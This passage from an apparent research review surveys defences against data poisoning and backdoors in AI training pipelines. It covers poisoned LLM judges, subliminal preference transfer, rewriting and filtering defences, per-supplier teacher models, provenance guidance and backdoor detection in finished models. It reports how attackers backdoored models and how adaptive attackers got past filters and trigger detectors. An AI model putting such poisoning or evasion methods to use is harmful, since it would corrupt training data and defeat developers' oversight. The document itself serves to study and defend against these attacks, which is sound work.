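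An attack may fail even when the certificate doesn't cover it. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker let an attacker alter 10% of a preference dataset, far more than the certificate for a vote of 20 models can cover. Voting still cut the success of the strongest attack from 48.9% to 5.7%. Voting would probably help much less if a generator had heavily poisoned every partition, because all the models would learn the same behaviour. A developer could restore the guarantee by training a separate generator for each partition on separate data, but that would mean training 1,000 generators.

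Dishonest suppliers cause a similar problem. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) note in *Defense via Consensus* that a supplier can corrupt every example it provides, so a limit on the number of poisoned examples doesn't describe the threat. If the developer knows where each example came from, putting each supplier's data in its own partition would limit each supplier to one vote.

### A trusted clean sample exists

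Many defences compare suspect data or a suspect model with a small sample that the developer believes is clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested what happens when a little poison gets into the sample:

| Defence | Poison in the sample | Result with a clean sample | Result with the poisoned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting poisoned pictures | 1 of 100 | 99.95% detected | 3.11% detected |
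| Removing a backdoor (Neural Cleanse) | 30 of 1,000 | Backdoor works 18.8% of the time | 62.7% |
| Removing a backdoor (I-BAU) | 8 of 1,000 | Backdoor works 12.6% of the time | 81.8% |

Checking the sample by hand doesn't solve this. In *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), people were good at spotting false labels, but the 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned pictures whose labels were correct. The paper's defence uses known poison as a reference, so it can benefit from examples that other defences would throw away.

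A developer could also take a random sample and hope it is clean. If a share $\rho$ of the data is poisoned, the chance that $m$ random examples contain no poison is $(1-\rho)^m$. For 100 examples, this is about 90% when $\rho$ is 0.1%, 37% when it is 1%, and less than 0.1% when it is 6.9%, the infection rate estimated for the slanted review summaries of Chaudhari and colleagues. Random sampling is therefore more promising for raw web data than for heavily poisoned synthetic data, which needs a comparison sample from a different, clean generator.

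### The data inspected is the data trained on

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a file since the developer inspected it, but not that the file was harmless. For web data, the developer has to inspect the saved copy, because a site may send faulty text to crawlers and a normal page to a reviewer's browser.

Rewriting and compression create new data after the originals have been inspected, so a biased paraphraser or a dishonest compression service can add poison while the hashes of the originals still match. The developer has to inspect the final version, together with any clean data that will be added to it later.

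### The filter, judge or generator is honest

Models that check training data can be poisoned through their own training data. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of the data used to train a language-model judge, which tripled the score it gave to the attacker's model. Poisoning 10% of a toxicity filter's training data made it pass toxic prompts 89% of the time. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review that gives the toxicity figure as 83.9%, concludes that a good benchmark score can't guarantee a judge's integrity. A poisoned judge can still score well because ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to contain the trigger that activates the attack.

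A judge can also influence a student without approving anything that looks bad. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased student model write five continuations for each of many lists of numbers. A judge instructed to love a certain animal then marked as preferred the continuation whose probability rose most under that instruction, and as rejected the one whose probability rose least. Training on these pairs increased the student's preference for the animal, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it. The student had written all the text, so the only outside influence was one choice per pair.

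The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas, and a second round of training sometimes strengthened it. But the student and judge were copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the main experiments used the judge's internal probabilities. An ordinary judge that writes a verdict might transmit much less.

Fixed, public filtering rules need less trust because anyone can read them. The risk is greater when one model scores or writes most of a dataset.

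### Where curated data helps the defender

Curated data can still be easier to defend than a web crawl. A developer who knows the suppliers can compare their data, limit how much each one provides and remove a bad supplier's work. Rando and Tramèr's universal backdoor needed 5% of the preference data to be poisoned. If no rater had supplied more than 1% of that data, at least five would have had to cooperate.

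People can also review small datasets by hand. At one minute per example, one person could read 10,000 examples in about 167 hours. At the same rate, the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3 would take more than 18,000 years without a break. Reviewers can check answers against a written brief and ask suppliers about odd ones, but they will miss poisoned examples that look normal.

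### Which assumptions hold at each entry point?

In this table, E marks a judgement based on experiments and R marks one based on reasoning. Many of the experiments tested only small models or a few kinds of attack.

| Assumption | Raw web data | Quality-selected data | Labelled and fine-tuning data | Synthetic data | Dataset distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison is rare and looks unusual | Holds for mismatched captions (E), doubtful for false claims (R) | Weak: poison reached about 45% of one set (E) | Holds for simple backdoors, fails for disguised ones (E) | Fails when most or all answers are tainted (E) | Holds in some tests, fails in others (E) |
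| Each example can be judged by itself | Holds for some gibberish, fails for opinions (E) | Fails for poison written to score well (E) | Often fails for harmless-looking poison (E) | Fails for hidden preferences (E) | Fails, because even clean pictures look strange (R) |
| The number of poisoned examples is bounded | May hold, but voting costs too much (R) | May hold, but a poisoned example that displaces a clean one counts twice (R) | Holds for a few bad examples (E), fails for a bad supplier (R) | Fails if the generator is poisoned (R) | Fails, because compression can change every example (R) |
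| A trusted clean sample exists | A small random sample is probably clean (R) | Less likely if selection concentrates poison (R) | Possible, but reviewers miss subtle poison (E) | Needs a separate, clean generator (R) | Buyers usually have none (R) |
| The data inspected is the data trained on | Fails for lists of addresses (E), holds for saved copies (R) | Holds for a finished file with a hash (R) | Holds for a finished file with a hash (R) | Fails if the developer checks only the source text (E) | Fails if the developer checks only the originals (E) |
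| The filter, judge or generator is honest | Mostly holds for fixed, public rules (R) | Depends on the scoring model (R) | Fails with a poisoned judge (E) | Fails with a poisoned generator (E) | Fails if the attacker runs the compression (E) |

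## Which defences act on the pipeline itself, and how well do they work?

A developer can rewrite or filter the training data, keep each supplier's data apart, record where it came from, and test the finished model. Researchers have measured how well most of these defences work, but usually on small models and seldom against an attacker who knew about the defence.

### Rewriting every example

Paraphrasing web pages with a clean model destroyed most triggers in Graf and colleagues' tests, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived. Paraphrasing also weakened the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer* but did not remove them. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tried to improve on paraphrasing by showing the rewriting model examples of harmless data. For each training example, a search program finds the three most similar examples in a collection the developer trusts.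 A language model then reads all four and rewrites the training example, with instructions to remove anything malicious.

They fine-tuned four open chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the first test, half of the 800 training examples were poisoned, and a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. In the second, the poison had no trigger and made up 2% of 5,000 examples. The table gives averages over the four models and, for the first test, also over five backdoors. The times run from rewriting to testing, for one backdoor on the largest model.

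| Defence | Backdoor success | Harmful requests answered after poisoning without a trigger | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% | 4.7 |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 61.9% | 6.4 |
| Rewriting with safety instructions | 40.2% | 59.8% | 5.3 |
| Rewriting with safety instructions and harmless examples | 30.7% | 31.1% | 6.5 |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | – | 33.7 |

CleanGen leaves the data alone and compares each token the finished model writes with the predictions of a trusted model, which makes it slow.

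Plain paraphrasing nearly halved the backdoors' success, but it did not help the two Llama models when the poison had no trigger. Adding harmless examples helped in both tests, though a lot of harm remained. The largest model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before the second attack and 33.4% after it, even with the best rewriting. Some of the remaining backdoor success may not come from the poisoning, because the two Qwen models complied with 20% and 27% of harmful requests before it.

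To test whether rewriting harms performance, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean set of example answers and trained the four models on it. The average score on seven standard tests rose by up to 1.5 points for three models and stayed the same for the fourth. These tests cover general knowledge and reasoning, so they might not reveal damage to specialised facts.

Halloran and Bhatt also prove that harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely. Let $B$ mean that the rewriter produces benign text and $M$ that it produces malicious text. Let $x$ be the original example and $b$ the harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem,

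$$\frac{p(B \mid x, b)}{p(M \mid x, b)} = \frac{p(b \mid B)}{p(b \mid M)} \cdot \frac{p(B \mid x)}{p(M \mid x)}.$$

The odds improve if the first factor on the right is greater than 1. The proof relies on this assumption and does not show how large the effect is, so the experiments are better evidence.

The tests did not include an attacker who expects rewriting. All five backdoors used unusual words or fixed phrases, which paraphrasing easily removes. Wu, Hong and colleagues used topics and formatting as triggers, and these survived paraphrasing almost every time. The defence also needs a clean collection of text to search. If an attacker had planted text there, the search might select it because it resembled the poisoned text.

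Rewriting fine-tuning data takes little compute. One graphics card rewrote the 800 short examples in 68 seconds. At that speed, rewriting the 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3 would take one card about 26 years, or a thousand cards about ten days. The actual time would be longer because web pages are longer than these examples.

### Filtering pictures and captions

Filters that judge one example at a time miss poison that looks normal. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that poisoned examples have to reinforce one another to change a model, for example by sharing a phrase or linking the same kind of picture to the same false description. It looks for such patterns across the whole dataset. It uses existing image and text models, so the developer doesn't have to train on the suspect data first, as with Zhao and Wressnegger's coreset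 defence.

TraceGuard takes six measurements of each example. One of them compares a picture's caption with the captions of the most similar pictures:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} e(y_i)\cdot e(y_j).$$

Here $e(y_i)$ is a numerical vector for the caption of picture $i$, and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains the $k = 10$ pictures most similar to that picture. If a picture of a dog has a caption about a cat, the similar pictures mostly have captions about dogs, so the score is low. Other measurements detect phrases that recur throughout the dataset, or test whether a caption fits its picture better without a certain phrase. Any one measurement alone would flag many clean examples, so TraceGuard looks for examples that rank as suspicious on several measurements, and estimates from the data how many to remove.

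In 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples on average. The next-best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean examples. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack worked at most 1% of the time against models trained on TraceGuard's filtered data.

Removing most of the poison did not always stop an attack. In one set-up, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison, but the attack's success rate barely changed, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, removing all the poison cut the success rate to 1.6%. Because the share of poison removed can be misleading, a filter's developers should retrain a model on the filtered data and measure how often the attack still succeeds.

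TraceGuard raised clean performance from 39.5% to 50.3% in one set-up but lowered it by about 14 points in another. Removing the same number of examples with perfect knowledge of the poison caused a similar drop, so the loss came from how much data TraceGuard removed rather than which examples it chose.

Li, Xiao and colleagues also tested TraceGuard against attackers who knew exactly how it works. In one case, the attacker disguised both the pictures and the text, and TraceGuard found only 1% of the poison. But the disguise also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4% to 8.1%, which supports the idea behind TraceGuard. In a different attack, however, varying the wording cut the share of poison found to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

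Rare poison may be a bigger problem. In tests of one attack at different poisoning rates, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. Carlini and colleagues needed to replace only 0.00025% of a web dataset for their attacks. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of the data in a clean mixture of sources, so a developer can't treat its removals as evidence of an attack.

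### One teacher for each supplier

Narang and colleagues compare data suppliers instead of individual examples. The developer trains a separate teacher model on each supplier's data. The teachers then jointly generate new answers to the training prompts, and a new student model trains on those answers. The finished product runs only the student, so it avoids the slow responses of Ghitu and Wicker's voting models.

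The teachers choose each token together. In the simplest version, a token's score is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

$$s(v) = \min_i \pi_i(v), \qquad \pi(v) = \frac{s(v)}{\sum_u s(u)},$$

where $\pi_i(v)$ is teacher $i$'s probability for token $v$. Suppose one supplier's data raises the probability of a product name from 1% to 40% in its teacher, while another teacher still gives it 1%. The score is 1%, whereas an average of the two would be 20.5%. Dividing by the sum can raise the final probability somewhat. A second version starts from the original model's probabilities and changes them only where all the teachers moved in the same direction, by the smallest of their changes.

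In one test, two teachers learned to end every answer with a joke. Each also learned a different hidden preference, one from number lists written by a model told to love pandas and the other from lists by a model told to love eagles. The student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, but its preference for the two animals exceeded the original model's by only 0.55 percentage points in total. The defence does not require finding the hidden preference in the data.

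Another test used four teachers that had all learned to sort short requests by purpose. Between one and three of them had also learned to give dangerous medical advice. The students sorted 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the original model, and gave dangerous advice in two to four of 80 answers. This held even when three teachers had learned to give such advice, because a single clean teacher can block a change that the others share.

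A larger panel of six teachers gave less reassuring results. Five had learned to give bad medical advice, and all six had learned to add jokes. Together, they gave bad advice in 5 of 320 answers, compared with 28 for a model trained on all the data at once. But the student trained on their answers gave bad advice 12 times and added a joke to only 203 answers, compared with the teachers' 251.

Requiring every teacher to agree can also remove useful behaviour. When one of four teachers had not learned to tell jokes, the combined model told none in 128 answers. When any three teachers agreeing was enough, it told jokes in 104 answers. In the medical test, however, the same rule let through 1 bad answer out of 80 when one teacher had bad data, 13 when two did and 36 when three did.

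Those three teachers had all trained on the same bad dataset, so their agreement was not independent evidence. Real suppliers could also all use the same poisoned language model to write their examples. Every teacher might then learn the same behaviour, and even a rule requiring unanimity would let it through. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that one attacker could pose as several suppliers, and they did not test suppliers who design their data around the rule. The method also requires one training run per supplier, another for the student, and computing time to write the new answers.

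### Recording where data came from

Provenance methods record where data came from and what has happened to it since. The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends different measures for each of three kinds of web data. It advises maintainers of "curated" lists of web addresses to publish hashes, download the items again periodically, and review or remove any that have changed.

For "collected" datasets, such as copies of Wikipedia, the agencies, like Carlini and colleagues, advise copying pages in a random order or holding back edits for review. They add that developers should use only copies that a trusted party has verified.

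Hashes don't help with the third kind, an ordinary web crawl. The agencies suggest looking for agreement instead, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This would hinder an attacker who had bought a few domains. But it could backfire if an attacker posted the same comment under thousands of articles, because the repetition would look like agreement. The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now.

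| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Whether a file has changed since someone computed the hash | Whether the file was harmless then |
| Digital signature | Who approved a version, and whether it has changed since | Whether that person was honest or careful |
| Source record | Where an example came from, and who or what changed it | Poison added before the record began, or steps that nobody recorded |
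| Comparison of page snapshots | What changed on a page between two dates | Poison present on both dates, or whether a change was malicious |

Snapshot comparison is easiest for pages that rarely change. On a news site, it would flag every new comment and correction, and a reviewer would still have to decide which were suspicious. The agencies themselves warn that reviewers may miss subtle edits.

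The NSA and its partners also recommend keeping every earlier version of the data in a signed database and stopping a training run if the signature check fails. OWASP recommends version control for datasets and a list of each model's components and their origins. Such records are most useful after a developer discovers poisoned data, because the developer can then find everything from the same supplier and every dataset derived from it. For synthetic data, the record would need to include which model wrote each example, since the developer could not identify a poisoned generator from the source text alone.

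In their 2025 guidance, the agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. This advice fits poorly with later experiments. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference to their backdoors, and Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data could activate poison that had no effect by itself.

In March 2026 the NSA co-signed a broader guide to AI supply chains, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). It adds advice to quarantine and test outside data before moving it to internal systems, but no longer separates curated, collected and crawled data. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, also recommends training models on different datasets and investigating any that behave differently, though it notes that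 this may be too costly for low-risk uses.

### Testing the finished model

Tests of the finished model can catch poison from any step of the pipeline, including steps that nobody recorded. Ordinary safety tests should catch the obvious cases. For example, after Halloran and Bhatt trained their largest model on poison without a trigger, it complied with 72% of harmful requests, up from 2.1%. A backdoor is harder to find because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

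Because models can memorise training data, Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner lets a suspect model generate text freely and searches the output for possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

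*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's free writing could reveal a less conspicuous trigger, an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was relevant, but it stood out clearly when the researchers compared the model's activations with those of another model. That text mentioned Harry Potter without the obsessive tone, so it would not have set off the backdoor, but a tester could have learned from it which subject to investigate. The researchers also tried their comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used model, and found the biggest difference on politically sensitive topics about China. They attribute this difference to deliberate censorship.

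A tester may be able to find a backdoor trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers in the parameters of two small language models. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed on all 16 models from an attacker who had adapted to it, and hiding the trigger this way did not weaken the attack. But that attacker controlled which parts of the model the fine-tuning changed, which someone who supplies only data can't do, so the method may work better against data poisoning than this result suggests.

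*BackFlush* (2026) describes a test for backdoors in which the developer deliberately adds another one to the model. Models that already contained backdoors had a lower initial error on the new one than a clean model did, because they had already learned something similar. The test requires a clean model for comparison, and the researchers demonstrated it on a model with only about a billion parameters.

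These methods look for specific triggers or unusual behaviour, so they may miss a mild preference. When GPT-5 questioned the models in *Phantom Transfer*, it often noticed that something was wrong but rarely worked out what.

A developer can watch for signs of the backdoor while the model is in use, rather than searching for the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes earlier experiments in which simple classifiers that read a model's activations detected when it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99%, where 50% is chance, without any information about the trigger. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work that found such detection unreliable and highly dependent on how much of the training data was poisoned.
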